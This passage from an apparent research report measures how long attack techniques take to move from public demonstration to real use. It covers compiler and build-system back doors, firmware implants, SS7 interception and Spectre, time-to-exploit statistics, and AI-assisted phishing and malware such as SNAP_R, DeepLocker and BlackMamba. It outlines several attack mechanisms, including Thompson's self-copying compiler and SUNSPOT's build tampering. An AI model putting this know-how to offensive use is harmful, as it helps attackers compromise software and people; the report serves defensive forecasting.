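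Covert channels could become more attractive to attackers at sites that successfully ban removable drives. ESET recommends removing or disabling USB ports where possible, and cleaning drives before anyone connects them to an isolated system. If a site enforced those rules, an attacker with malware inside could no longer easily get data out on a USB drive, and might then decide that placing an antenna across the street was worth the risk.

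## Firmware, processor, compiler and phone-network attacks, 1984 to 2026

Attackers have mostly ignored radio covert channels, probably because USB drives do the same job with less trouble. Easier methods have also limited attacks on other things that users have to trust, such as the tools that build programs and the chips that run them. Attacks on the telephone network were an exception, and thieves began using them two years after a public demonstration.

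### A compiler with a hidden back door

A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into a program that a computer can run. In October 1983 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, gave a prize lecture about a compiler that secretly added a back door, a hidden way in, to other programs. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how to do it:

1. Change the compiler's source code so that it recognizes the Unix login program and makes it accept an extra password. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can see this change.
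2. Add a second change that recognizes the source of the compiler itself and inserts both changes into it. This part has to be able to reproduce its own code.
3. Compile the altered compiler, install it, and restore the original source.

Anyone who then compiles the clean source with the installed compiler gets another compiler with the same back door, and cannot find it by reading the source code.

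Thompson got the idea from a US Air Force review of Multics, an earlier operating system. research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) dates that review to June 1974 and Thompson's working code to June 1975 at the latest. Thompson got another group at Bell Labs, where he worked, to copy the compiler. The group noticed that the compiler grew slightly each time it compiled itself, and eventually broke the self-copying without finding out what it was. Like the Xerox worms, this was an experiment inside one company, so it doesn't count as a real attack.

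### Induc, XcodeGhost and SolarWinds

The Induc virus appeared 25 years after the lecture and infected Delphi, a popular programming tool. It altered a file of ready-made code that Delphi adds to the programs it compiles. Every program then compiled on an infected computer contained the virus, even though the programmer's own source code did not. Each of these programs could infect the Delphi installation of any other programmer who ran it.

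*A short history of Induc*, published on Kaspersky Lab's Securelist, traces infected files to November or December 2008. Nobody identified the virus until August 2009, when a Russian programmer named Aleksandr Alekseev did so and alerted antivirus companies. By then it had infected a media player, a messaging program and some Brazilian Trojans for stealing bank details, because the Trojan writers' own computers were infected.

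Induc did nothing except spread, which helped it escape notice. Kaspersky Lab doubted that criminals would adopt the method, because they had simpler ones. But in August 2011 a new version began to download other malware, including a password stealer (Lipovský, 2011, *Win32/Induc.C*). Lipovský thought that Thompson's paper had influenced the original version. If so, Induc is one of the few cases here with evidence that a malware author drew on published research.

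XcodeGhost spread through altered copies of Xcode, Apple's tool for writing iPhone apps. The official download was nearly three gigabytes and could be very slow in China, so some developers got it from other sites. In about March 2015, someone posted links to the altered copies on Chinese programming forums. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* describes an extra file in a folder that Xcode searches for standard components. This file caused Xcode to add the attacker's code to apps without their developers' knowledge, and the apps sent details of users' phones to the attacker. Some of the infected apps passed Apple's review. Palo Alto Networks' *More Details on the XcodeGhost Malware and Affected iOS Apps* counts more than 39 infected apps, including WeChat.

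The best-known victim of this kind of attack is SolarWinds, whose Orion software helped many large companies and US government agencies manage their networks. Intruders got into its development systems on 4 September 2019, according to Krebs on Security (2021). They later installed a program called SUNSPOT, which CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* dates to 20 February 2020. SUNSPOT checked every second whether the server was compiling Orion. If so, it replaced one source file with a version containing a back door, then restored the original after the build. It also checked that the original was the version it expected, because a mismatch might have made the build fail and led the developers to investigate. Customers then installed the back door as part of an ordinary update.

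| Attack | Began | Time after Thompson's lecture | What it altered | Did it spread itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induc | Late 2008 | 25 years | Code supplied with the compiler | Yes |
| XcodeGhost | About March 2015 | 31 years | Apple's programming tools | No |
| SolarWinds | February 2020 | 36 years | One source file, during each build | No |

All three used Thompson's main idea, that a program can contain a back door its source code doesn't show, but none used the self-copying compiler. A developer could remove XcodeGhost by reinstalling Xcode from Apple, whereas Thompson's back door would survive recompiling the compiler from clean source. That stronger attack doesn't seem to have appeared in the wild, so its lag is at least 43 years. The lag for the broader technique of tampering with the tools that build software is 25 years.

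Thompson's code was only 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script, so difficulty doesn't explain the wait. The self-copying stage protects the attack from customers who read the compiler's source and recompile it, but hardly anyone does that. As research!rsc points out, most people run programs whose source they can't see, and programmers routinely download code from strangers. So attackers can get the same result with less work. Compromising one developer also became more rewarding once people got most of their software and updates over the internet.

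Defenders now have a test for Thompson's attack as well. David A. Wheeler's "diverse double-compiling" first compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler. The resulting compiler and the suspect one then each compile that same source, and the two results should be identical. Before comparing the results, developers must remove harmless differences, such as dates stored in the finished program.

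### Start-up firmware

Firmware is software stored in a device's own chips. A PC's start-up firmware, called the BIOS on older machines and UEFI on newer ones, runs before Windows. Malware hidden there can reinfect the computer every time it starts, even if the owner reinstalls Windows or replaces the disk.

At a conference in January 2006, John Heasman, a consultant at a British security company, showed that malicious code in the BIOS could read a computer's memory and give an attacker extra powers. Lemos (2006), in *Researchers*, reported that Greg Hoglund, an expert on rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence), expected malware to use the method in "about one month" because the programming tools were free and easy to use. But Heasman thought the obstacles were "numerous", and said that almost all machines had a physical guard against changes to the BIOS, such as a jumper on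 the motherboard.

The technique took five years and eight months to reach real attacks. In September 2011 antivirus companies reported Mebromi, which infected computers in China. Mebromi needed full control of Windows before it could copy the BIOS, add its own module and write the result back to the chip. Whenever the computer started, the module checked whether the disk was still infected and reinfected it if necessary. Giuliani, who analysed Mebromi for the security company Webroot, thought it was closely based on IceLord, a public proof of concept from 2007 that attacked the same make of BIOS.

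The lag before Mebromi depends on which demonstration is the starting point. Counting from IceLord gives about four years, which is a better figure than later starting points give because IceLord already did much the same as Mebromi, though only on one make of BIOS. Anibal Sacco and Alfredo Ortega presented a more general method in March 2009 (Fisher, 2009, *Researchers unveil persistent BIOS attack methods*), and counting from their talk gives two and a half years. Writing as .aLS and Alfredo (2009) in *Persistent BIOS Infection*, they said they had found no earlier public example of a working, general-purpose BIOS infection. Heasman's talk is too early a starting point because he had tested only some of the functions an implant would need.

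Hoglund was right that the code was fairly easy to write, but his forecast was wrong by a factor of almost seventy. He gave little weight to whether criminals would want it. Giuliani explained that most didn't because infecting a large number of PCs would have meant supporting all the different BIOS versions that makers used, whereas ordinary rootkits on the disk worked on nearly every PC and could stay hidden for months. When a reader objected that many organizations buy all their computers from one manufacturer, Giuliani agreed that Mebromi's method could suit targeted attacks.

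In September 2018, ESET's *LoJax* described the first UEFI rootkit that researchers had found on a victim's computer. ESET attributed it to Sednit, also called Fancy Bear, the group that the US Justice Department blamed for hacking the Democratic National Committee in 2016. The targets were mostly government bodies in the Balkans and central and eastern Europe.

Sednit copied much of its malware's design from LoJack, a legitimate anti-theft program. LoJack has a module in the firmware of many laptops so that it can survive a thief wiping the disk. In 2009 researchers described how LoJack worked, and in 2014 others showed that an attacker could redirect it to a hostile server. By early 2017 Sednit was using altered copies of LoJack's Windows program. In at least one case it also installed its own firmware module, which worked only on machines whose firmware protections were faulty or badly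 configured.

Sednit may have turned to firmware because an easier method had stopped working. In 2013 and 2014 it used a bootkit, malware that runs from the disk just before Windows starts, and ESET noted that UEFI had made this kind of bootkit impossible. That may also explain why nine and a half years passed between Sacco and Ortega's talk and the discovery of LoJax, although attacks like this probably began before they were publicly reported. Kaspersky later found another UEFI implant, CosmicStrand, which had apparently been in use since the end of 2016.

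### Firmware attacks that spies had first

The leaked NSA catalogue that lists Cottonmouth also includes BIOS implants, according to slides from the ShmooCon (2015) security conference. Its pages date from about 2008. If the agency was already using the implants then, the lag from IceLord was about one year instead of four. If it began using them before IceLord appeared, the lag would be negative.

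The evidence that real attacks came before demonstrations is stronger for hard-disk firmware. A hard disk contains a small computer that controls what data the main computer receives when it reads the disk. An attacker who rewrites the disk's firmware can hide data from antivirus software and restore malware after the owner erases the disk. Jeroen Domburg, a Dutch engineer, demonstrated this kind of tampering in the summer of 2013, and Jonas Zaddach and colleagues presented an academic version that December.

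In 2015 Kaspersky exposed the Equation Group, a spying operation that many researchers link to the NSA. Eclypsium's *Firmware Attack Timeline* names two of its toolsets, EquationDrug and Grayfish. Kaspersky found that each had a component for rewriting hard-disk firmware, with build dates of 2010 and 2013. Programmers can fake build dates, but if the earlier one is correct, the group had the technique about three years before the public demonstrations. A forecaster in 2012 who looked only at published research would have thought that nobody had made it work yet.

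### Intercepting text messages

Telephone companies use a system called SS7 to tell one another where to send calls and messages. Engel's *SS7* traces the system's weakness to the 1980s, when there were only a few operators, either state-controlled or very large. They trusted each other, so the designers included no way to check who had sent an instruction. If a foreign operator reports that a customer's phone has just joined its network, the home operator may accept this without checking and send the customer's text messages there.

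Tobias Engel, of the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, showed in 2008 how to locate phones through SS7. On 27 December 2014 he demonstrated call interception before a live audience. *Hackers demo network-level call interception* (Sambandaraksa, 2015) describes how he sent false messages from a laptop to stop a phone from making calls and to divert calls to another phone. An eavesdropper could use the diversion to record a conversation.

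Two years and about three weeks later, in mid-January 2017, criminals used SS7 to rob German bank customers. They already had the customers' passwords, so they redirected the text messages containing the banks' one-time codes and used the codes to approve transfers. The mobile operator O2-Telefonica confirmed the attack and told the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung that it had come through a foreign provider's network, according to International Business Times' *SS7 hack*. The newspaper's report did not make clear how many victims there were, which banks were affected or how much was stolen.

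Access to SS7 was probably the main obstacle. Engel (2014) warned in the announcement of his talk that it was "getting easier and easier". By 2017 access cost around 1,000 euros, according to a Süddeutsche Zeitung figure repeated in *Criminals are Now Exploiting SS7 Flaws to Hack Smartphone Two-Factor Authentication Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2017). One successful theft could easily cover that. Other criminals had also been stealing bank passwords and moving the money for years, so the thieves could add interception to an existing business.

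The two-year lag applies only to theft. Before 2017, SS7 attacks were typically the work of governments and surveillance contractors, according to *We Were Warned About Flaws in the Mobile Data Backbone for Years* (2017), a news article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. *SS7 Phone-Switch Flaw Enabled Surveillance* (Schneier on Security, 2015) mentions a company called Defentek that advertised a system for secretly tracking any phone in the world. SS7 attacks may well have been used for spying before they were demonstrated, though the first use has no reliable public date.

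Lieu had volunteered for a test of the attack. John Hering, founder of the security company Lookout, said at the time that the average person didn't have to worry about most such attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers exploited SS7 flaws to empty Germans’ bank accounts*. That was reasonable while the main users were spies, who choose their targets, but it stopped being true when thieves found a way to make money from ordinary customers.

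### Blue Pill, Rowhammer and Spectre

Three well-known attacks on processors and memory seem to have no publicly confirmed malicious use as of December 2026.

Joanna Rutkowska presented Blue Pill in August 2006. It used a feature of new AMD processors to move a running copy of Windows into a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer controlled by a program called a hypervisor. Windows would keep working normally while the attacker's hypervisor monitored everything it did. Rutkowska argued that this could be impossible to detect, but other researchers thought the small delays it caused would make it detectable.

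In the closest real case to Blue Pill, which the security company Mandiant reported in 2022, spies put back doors into hypervisors that companies were already using to run their servers. The intruders needed administrator rights on those hypervisors, and they did not slip a new one underneath a running system, as Blue Pill does. If that difference means the case doesn't count, Blue Pill's lag is at least 20 years.

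Rowhammer works because memory cells are packed tightly together. Reading one row rapidly can disturb the charge in the next row and change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Intel described the effect in 2014. In March 2015, Google researchers published working exploits that changed the bits controlling access to memory, which let an ordinary program take over the computer. The lag from demonstration to real attacks is at least 11 years and nine months. An attacker must already be running a program on the machine, the attack works only on susceptible memory chips, and many software flaws give the same control more reliably.

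Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits the way processors save time by guessing what a program will do next. If a guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the work leaves traces in its cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker can cause the processor to make a wrong guess that involves secret data, then time later operations to work out what the data was. Processor and software makers began releasing defences almost immediately. An attacker who can already run code on a computer often has a quicker way to steal passwords, such as installing ordinary malware.

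In early 2021, the researcher Julien Voisin found working Spectre exploits on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for antivirus programs to check. One of them could read protected password data on a vulnerable Linux computer. The exploits appeared to come from Canvas, a commercial toolkit for authorized security testing.

A sample like this proves that somebody had working code by the upload date, but not that anyone used it against a victim, because researchers, professional testers and criminals all upload files to VirusTotal. A sample alone would not meet CISA's standard for exploitation, so Spectre is still a censored case, with a lag of at least eight years and 11 months. However, a lack of working code can no longer explain the absence of a confirmed attack.

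### Who gains, and who would notice

| Technique | Lag | Who could gain | Easier method | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with software builds | 25 years | Spies, thieves who want many victims | Infected emails, stolen passwords | Probably, as many people get the same program |
| Thompson's self-copying compiler | At least 43 years | Spies | Altering a file during the build | Only with special tests |
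| Start-up firmware | About 4 years | Mostly spies | Rootkits on the disk | Seldom |
| Hard-disk firmware | About minus 3 years | Spies | Rootkits on the disk | Very seldom |
| Interception through SS7 | 2 years for theft, perhaps negative for spying | Thieves and spies | Tricking people into revealing codes | Yes for theft, seldom for spying |
| Blue Pill | At least 20 years | Mostly spies | Ordinary rootkits | Disputed |
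| Rowhammer | At least 11 years | Intruders who want more control | Software flaws | Perhaps, if it crashes the computer |
| Spectre | At least 8 years | Intruders who want secrets | Password-stealing malware | Very seldom |

Of these techniques, criminals adopted SS7 attacks fastest, because those attacks completed a theft they already knew how to carry out. Firmware implants help an intruder stay on a computer but don't bring in money by themselves. They are more useful to spies, who may want to watch one ministry for years and have the resources to adapt their tools to its computers.

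Defenders are more likely to block some of the easier methods than others. Instead of using Thompson's compiler attack, attackers can tamper with software in many other ways, and defenders are unlikely to block all of them soon. The main alternative to firmware implants was malware on the disk, so implants became more attractive when UEFI blocked some of that malware. For Rowhammer and Spectre, a forecaster should watch how hard it is to take over a computer through ordinary software flaws. If those flaws became scarce, attackers would have more reason to use Rowhammer and Spectre.

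A lack of recorded use is also much better evidence for some techniques than for others. Bank customers notice missing money, so a long series of SS7 thefts before 2017 would probably have come to light. Spectre only reads data and normally leaves nothing in a computer's logs. A careful spy could have used it several times since 2018 without anyone finding out, so the lack of a recorded attack since then is weak evidence that nobody has used it.

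## From published flaw to attack: measured intervals, 2008 to 2026

Techniques such as firmware implants are too few and too varied to give a reliable average lag. Flaws in specific software are far more numerous. The main public list of them, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), began in 1999 with 321 entries and held almost 400,000 by October 2026. Researchers have dated attacks on several thousand of these flaws.

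### What "time to exploit" measures

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how a flaw usually gets onto the CVE list. Whoever finds the flaw tells the software's maker, and often allows 90 days for a fix before publishing any details. An organization authorized by the CVE programme, often the maker itself, reserves a number for the flaw and publishes the record when the flaw becomes public, usually together with a patch.

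*Time to exploit* is the number of days from one of these events, normally the patch or the CVE record, to the first known attack. If a company releases a patch on 10 March and the first known attack comes on 15 March, the time to exploit is five days. The flaw is an *n-day*, meaning attackers first used it after the patch. If an investigator later finds traces of an attack on 1 March, the time to exploit becomes minus nine days and the flaw is reclassified as a zero-day.

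The interval can also be positive or negative depending on which event starts it. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, found that exploit code appeared on average 37 days after the patch but 23 days before the CVE record. Vendors sometimes hold back the record to give customers time to update. Sources also end the interval at different events. VulnCheck, a security company, counts up to the day it added the flaw to its own catalogue of flaws used in attacks, which may be well after the attack.

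### Ten months in secret

In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), Bilge and Dumitras measured how long attackers had been using flaws before anyone published them. Their data came from Symantec antivirus customers who had agreed to report the program files they downloaded, harmless or not. It covered about 300 million files on 11 million computers, starting in February 2008.

Bilge and Dumitras took published flaws, looked up the malware that Symantec had linked to each one, and searched the records for the earliest download of those files. This could uncover earlier attacks because the records included files that nobody yet knew were malicious. If a download came before the flaw's publication, they had found a zero-day attack.

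They found 18, of which 11 had not previously been known as zero-days. The attacks had lasted between 19 days and 30 months before publication, with an average of 312 days. Dumitraș's *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks* gives the median as eight months. The longest attack involved the Windows shortcut flaw that Stuxnet used. These durations are minimums, since an attack could have started before it reached a Symantec customer. The method also missed many cases, including attacks that didn't use a program file. Symantec's own analysts counted 43 zero-days in the same four years.

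Fifteen of the 18 attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After the flaws were made public, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. Criminals often repackage one exploit many times to get past antivirus software, which would inflate Bilge and Dumitras's count of new malicious files, but the two researchers doubted that this could explain so large an increase. More probably, a few attackers had used each flaw quietly and many others copied them once it was public.

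### Why the median was 2 days and the mean was 91

*Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) studied the publication of proof-of-concept exploit code, not its use in attacks. Of 75,807 flaws, 3,164 had public exploits by the end of the six-year study. For those, the median time to publication of an exploit was two days and the mean was 91 days.

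A few very slow cases can produce a gap like this. If exploits for five flaws appeared after 0, 1, 2, 30 and 422 days, the median, or middle value, would be 2 days and the mean would be 91. If the slowest exploit had instead taken 22 days, the mean would be 11 and the median would still be 2. The mean can therefore fall sharply because of the slowest cases alone, while the typical case stays the same.

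This matters because the best-known figures on attacks are means. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, measures them from the release of the patch. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives the figures up to 2023, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the later ones.

| Period | Mean time to exploit |
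|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | minus 1 day |
| 2025 | minus 7 days (estimate) |

Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) concludes from the latest figure that attackers are routinely exploiting flaws before a patch exists.

### Most flaws are never attacked

All these averages leave out the great majority of flaws, which have no recorded attack. Duo, a security company, reported that researchers had found attacks on 473 of the more than 17,000 flaws published in 2019, or just under 3 per cent. Mosk followed about 103,000 flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026. By late October 2026 attackers had used about 1.6 per cent of them.

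Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) offer an explanation based on effort in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*. Writing a reliable exploit takes skilled work. The median time to write one was 22 days in a RAND Corporation study of more than 200 zero-days, described in *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017). Keeping an existing exploit going takes much less work, because criminals can automate the small changes that hide it from antivirus software. Allodi, Massacci and Williams therefore assume that criminals who attack large numbers of computers will keep using an old exploit for as long as it is profitable.

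Their model uses these quantities:

- N is the number of computers the attacker might target.
- θ is the fraction of them that the attacker's present exploits work on, and θ′ is the fraction after adding a new exploit.
- λ is the rate at which owners patch, so that after time t the present exploits still work on Nθe^(−λt) computers.
- C is the cost of developing the new exploit, and r is the revenue from each computer.
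- δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income.

With some simplifying assumptions, the best time to introduce the new exploit is

T* = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × (θ′ − θ)N]

provided that the part in square brackets is at least 1. The attacker waits longer if the exploit is expensive, and less long if each computer earns more. The term (θ′ − θ)N is the number of extra computers that the new exploit opens up. For a second flaw in the same version of the same program it is zero, because every computer with one flaw also has the other. The model therefore predicts that criminals will seldom bother with a second exploit for the same version, and that they will typically wait more than 100 days before introducing a new one.

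Allodi and colleagues used attack records to infer when criminals change exploits. The records came from Symantec and covered more than a million computers, some for three years. Comparing successive attacks on similar machines gave about 2.3 million observations. The later attack in a pair could use the same flaw as the earlier one, a flaw in a different version of the same software, or a different flaw in the same version. The model predicts that repeats of the same flaw will be the most common and different flaws in the same version the rarest.

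Pairs of attacks using the same exploit were the most common kind in all four types of software examined. Even among pairs 1,000 days apart, about a fifth used the same exploit. The predicted order of the two less common kinds of pair held for browser plug-ins, but the two were about equally frequent for server software, and the order was reversed for Internet Explorer.

A single pair of flaws caused the Internet Explorer result. The published exploit for one was almost a copy of the exploit for the other, with the variables renamed, so the second took almost no work to write. This exception fits the theory well, because the theory says attackers wait to avoid the work of writing a new exploit.

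The evidence is still indirect. The statistical model explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines each pair of attacks hit. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that the same pattern could arise if few people could write exploits, though they think the busy underground trade in exploits makes this unlikely. Antivirus records may also exaggerate the share of old exploits, because the software detects familiar attacks more reliably than new ones. The theory also covers only criminals who attack in bulk, so it leaves out spies with a single target.

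Exploits eventually become less effective. Attackers have the most success with a flaw in the two years after its publication, according to the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), quoted in Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024).

### How good are the dates?

Any claim about how quickly attacks follow a flaw's publication depends on knowing when the attacks began, and there is surprisingly little evidence of that. Cédric Bonhomme and Alexandre Dulaunoy, of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, collected every public, machine-readable date they could find for 3,758 flaws with evidence of attacks, then traced each date to the record that supplied it (*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, 2026).

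| Where the earliest attack date came from | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The day a catalogue listed the flaw | 2,488 | 66% |
| First detection, nearly always by a honeypot | 875 | 23% |
| Posts on Telegram, sorted by a language model | 343 | 9% |
| Other reports | 50 | 1% |

A listing shows only that an attack had happened by that date. Catalogues also add old flaws in batches. CISA listed 287 flaws on 3 November 2021, the day its catalogue opened, and some of the attacks were years old. In all, 1,041 of the dates fell on days when a catalogue listed or imported a batch.

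Mistakes in a single source can greatly change the results. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first measurement, 40 per cent of the attack dates were actually dates when someone published exploit code, because one data-collecting program had mislabelled them. Correcting the labels cut the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86. Another catalogue had filled in 11 per cent of its listing dates by copying the CVE record's publication time, so those entries looked like attacks on the day of publication or a fraction of a second before it.

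After these corrections, and with the batches left out, the first evidence of an attack came before publication for only 69 flaws. For 2,389 others it came a median of 298 days afterwards. Google's mean for 2025 was seven days before the patch. The two figures don't really conflict, since Google counts from the patch and uses its own investigations, while Bonhomme and Dulaunoy counted from publication and mostly had the dates on which someone updated a list. Neither figure is a neutral measure of how fast attackers are.

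For *The CVE Wayback Machine* (2023), Pauley, Barford and McDaniel rented a constantly changing set of cloud servers and recorded attacks on five million internet addresses over two years. They saw attacks on 63 newly published flaws. In half the cases, the attacks began more than 30 days before CISA listed the flaw. About 90 per cent of the 63 flaws were already public when the first attack arrived, whereas most of the flaws in Mandiant's sample for 2023 were zero-days. The samples probably differ because the rented servers attracted people who scan the whole internet, while Mandiant's clients include organizations that attackers chose to target.

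### Project Glasswing

The number of published flaws rose suddenly in April 2026. Anthropic had developed Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small group of organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, early access to the model so they could check their own software and open-source programs. IBM became the 13th firm to join in May, and about 150 more organizations got access in June.

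Mosk used this to study what attackers do when they have many more flaws to choose from. Anthropic's rules excluded Chinese companies throughout, so Mosk used 267 of them as the main comparison group. Mosk also used 26 large firms from other countries for comparison, up to the end of May.

The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120 per cent relative to the Chinese firms', or 36 extra flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of the most damaging kinds of flaw rose even more. Public exploit code grew roughly as fast as disclosures. The number of Glasswing-firm flaws with public exploit code grew by about two-thirds relative to the other large firms.

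Both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the flaws that the 13 firms published each month, counting attacks within three months of publication and using evidence up to 28 October 2026. The share of flaws attacked fell because the firms published more flaws. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the firms' flaws within a month of publication, and that share then fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms.

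Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive but not established, since only 13 firms had access and some comparisons were not statistically significant. The data on the number of attacked flaws rule out a doubling, but not a moderate rise or fall. They also don't show that the firms beat attackers to the flaws attackers were going to use. If the firms had, the number of zero-days in their products should have dropped from its usual four or so a month, but by October it hadn't.

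Still, attackers seem to have passed over flaws that looked useful. A widely used system that scores the chance of an attack in the next 30 days rated the new flaws no lower than earlier ones. Allodi and colleagues' model would predict roughly this behavior from attackers, because a criminal who already has a working exploit for a version of Windows gains little from ten more flaws in that version, even if somebody else has published the code to exploit them.

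The result comes from a period when defenders had Mythos and attackers didn't. In the model, the reason to wait disappears as the cost of an exploit approaches zero, so attackers with an equally good tool might behave differently. AI agents can already write some working exploits in tests. Many more flaws may also be disclosed. Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones within a month and had not yet disclosed most of them. The study also can't show whether attacks are coming sooner, because it has only five cases after the launch in which attackers first exploited a Glasswing flaw within 90 days after its publication.

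### Has the lag collapsed?

The security company Rapid7 (2026) announced that "the predictive window has collapsed". It reported that the number of newly published serious flaws with confirmed attacks rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. This count doesn't measure how quickly the attacks followed publication. Rapid7 also reported a shorter median interval, but that interval ends when CISA lists the flaw, so it would also shrink if CISA's staff worked faster.

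Google's averages, which fell from 63 days to minus seven, are better evidence of a change. Faster reactions to patches can't explain the whole fall, because the negative values come from attackers who knew about the flaw before the patch existed.

Some of the fall comes from a change in the mix of flaws in the sample. According to TechRadar's *Attackers are getting worryingly good at exploiting zero-days, Google Mandiant says*, zero-days made up about 60 per cent of the attacked flaws in Mandiant's data in earlier years and 70 per cent in 2023. Suppose attackers always use zero-days 20 days before the patch and n-days 80 days after it. With 60 per cent zero-days, the mean is 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × 80, or 20 days. With 70 per cent, it halves to 10 days, even though attackers are no faster.

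The larger share of zero-days in 2023 doesn't prove a steady trend either. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) reports that Google observed 97 exploited zero-days that year, over 50 per cent more than in 2022 but fewer than the 106 in 2021.

Better detection can also lower the average. If investigators find that spies had been using a flaw for two years before its patch, that one case subtracts about 730 days from the total. In Mosk's data, the first evidence of an attack came a median of 175 days after publication for attacked flaws in Chinese products, many of them home routers and cameras. For attacked flaws in the Glasswing firms' products, the median was zero days. Attackers may well have been slower to use the flaws in Chinese products, but fewer people were watching those devices, and Mosk attributes the gap to slower detection.

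Recent years can also look fast because more of their flaws are censored, meaning that their first attacks may not have happened yet. By December 2026, a flaw published in December 2025 can have a measured time to exploit of at most a year, while one from 2018 can have a time of eight years. Mosk avoids this problem by following every flaw for the same length of time.

Some of the change is probably real. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that Mandiant also saw attackers exploit n-days sooner after disclosure. But quick attacks are not new. Of the flaws published between 2008 and 2011 that Bilge and Dumitras saw attackers use, exploits for 42 per cent appeared within 30 days of disclosure. In 2001, Code Red appeared 25 days after the flaw it used was disclosed. The evidence supports a modest speed-up after disclosure and a larger role for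 zero-days in the attacks that Mandiant investigates. "Collapsed" is too strong, because nobody has separated the effect of faster attacks from changes in detection and in the sample. A fair test would include only n-days, detect attacks the same way each year, follow every flaw for the same length of time and compare medians.

### From flaws to techniques

Even a perfect measurement of time to exploit would provide little information about how long new techniques take to reach real attacks, because the attackers in these studies already have everything but the exploit. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* describes an experiment with decoy servers by the security company Trustwave. Attackers hit the servers six days after exploit code was published for one flaw and 17 days after it was published for another. Three established botnets sent about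 95 per cent of the exploit attempts, and their operators could add a new exploit to a system that was already running.

The short intervals are a guide only to cases like WannaCry, where attackers had everything they needed except an exploit. This holds even with thousands of flaws to study, because most of the attacks repeat a few old techniques.

The share of flaws that are attacked doesn't carry over to techniques either. Many flaws go unused because another flaw opens the same computers, and a new technique may have no such substitute. The reasoning about cost probably does apply to techniques. Spies kept using USB drives to cross air gaps, and criminals kept using rootkits on the disk, while those methods still worked. Anyone forecasting when attackers will adopt a new technique should therefore check whether the attackers' current method is failing and whether the new one has become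 much cheaper.

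## AI in attacks run by people, 2016 to 2026

Language models have made it easier to do work that used to need a skilled person, such as writing a convincing letter in a foreign language or adapting a program to an unfamiliar network. Researchers demonstrated most of these uses before anyone reported an attacker doing the same, so the usual rule for measuring the lag applies to them. This section covers only attacks run by people, since break-ins that nobody intended have different causes.

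### Automated phishing and a lock that recognizes faces

At the Black Hat conference in August 2016, John Seymour and Philip Tully of the security company ZeroFOX presented SNAP_R, a program for *spear phishing*, which is fraud using messages tailored to each recipient. It picked promising Twitter users, read their recent posts, and tweeted each one a link with a message about a subject they had mentioned. In a contest with a journalist, SNAP_R sent tweets to 819 people and got 275 to click (34 per cent), while the journalist reached 129 and got 49 to click (38 per cent). SNAP_R worked about six times as fast.

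Twitter suited the program because people there expected short messages and bad grammar. A longer fraudulent email needed better writing than software could produce in 2016. ChatGPT removed that obstacle when OpenAI released it in November 2022, and people on criminal forums were discussing uses for it within weeks. Firmer evidence came in February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI reported that state-backed groups had used chatbots to draft phishing messages, among other things. The lag from demonstration to reported use was therefore seven and a half years, or about a year less if the forum posts count.

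But drafting was only part of what SNAP_R did. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a closer match. A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage used AI to build lists of targets from public information, register web addresses, send the phishing emails and watch for successful break-ins. If only the whole sequence counts, the lag is more than nine years.

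IBM researchers presented DeepLocker at the same conference in August 2018. They hid an encrypted copy of WannaCry in a video-conferencing program and derived the decryption key from a neural network's output for the face in front of the camera. Only the intended victim's face produced the right key. An analyst who took the program apart would find neither the key nor a description of the victim.

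Nobody has publicly confirmed an attack of this kind, so DeepLocker is a censored case with a lag of at least eight years and three months. Attackers can get much the same effect more simply. Gauss, a spying program that Kaspersky Lab exposed in 2012, had an encrypted section whose key came from the names of folders on the intended computer, and Kaspersky's analysts couldn't decrypt it. A hidden DeepLocker would look like an ordinary application on every computer except its target's, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that no such attack has happened.

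### Malware that asks a model for instructions

In March 2023 the security company HYAS demonstrated BlackMamba, a program that recorded keystrokes. Each time it ran, it used an OpenAI model to write the recording code and then executed that code in memory, so the file itself contained none of it. Antivirus software that looks for a fixed sequence of code would have had none to find, the same weakness that Cohen described in 1984.

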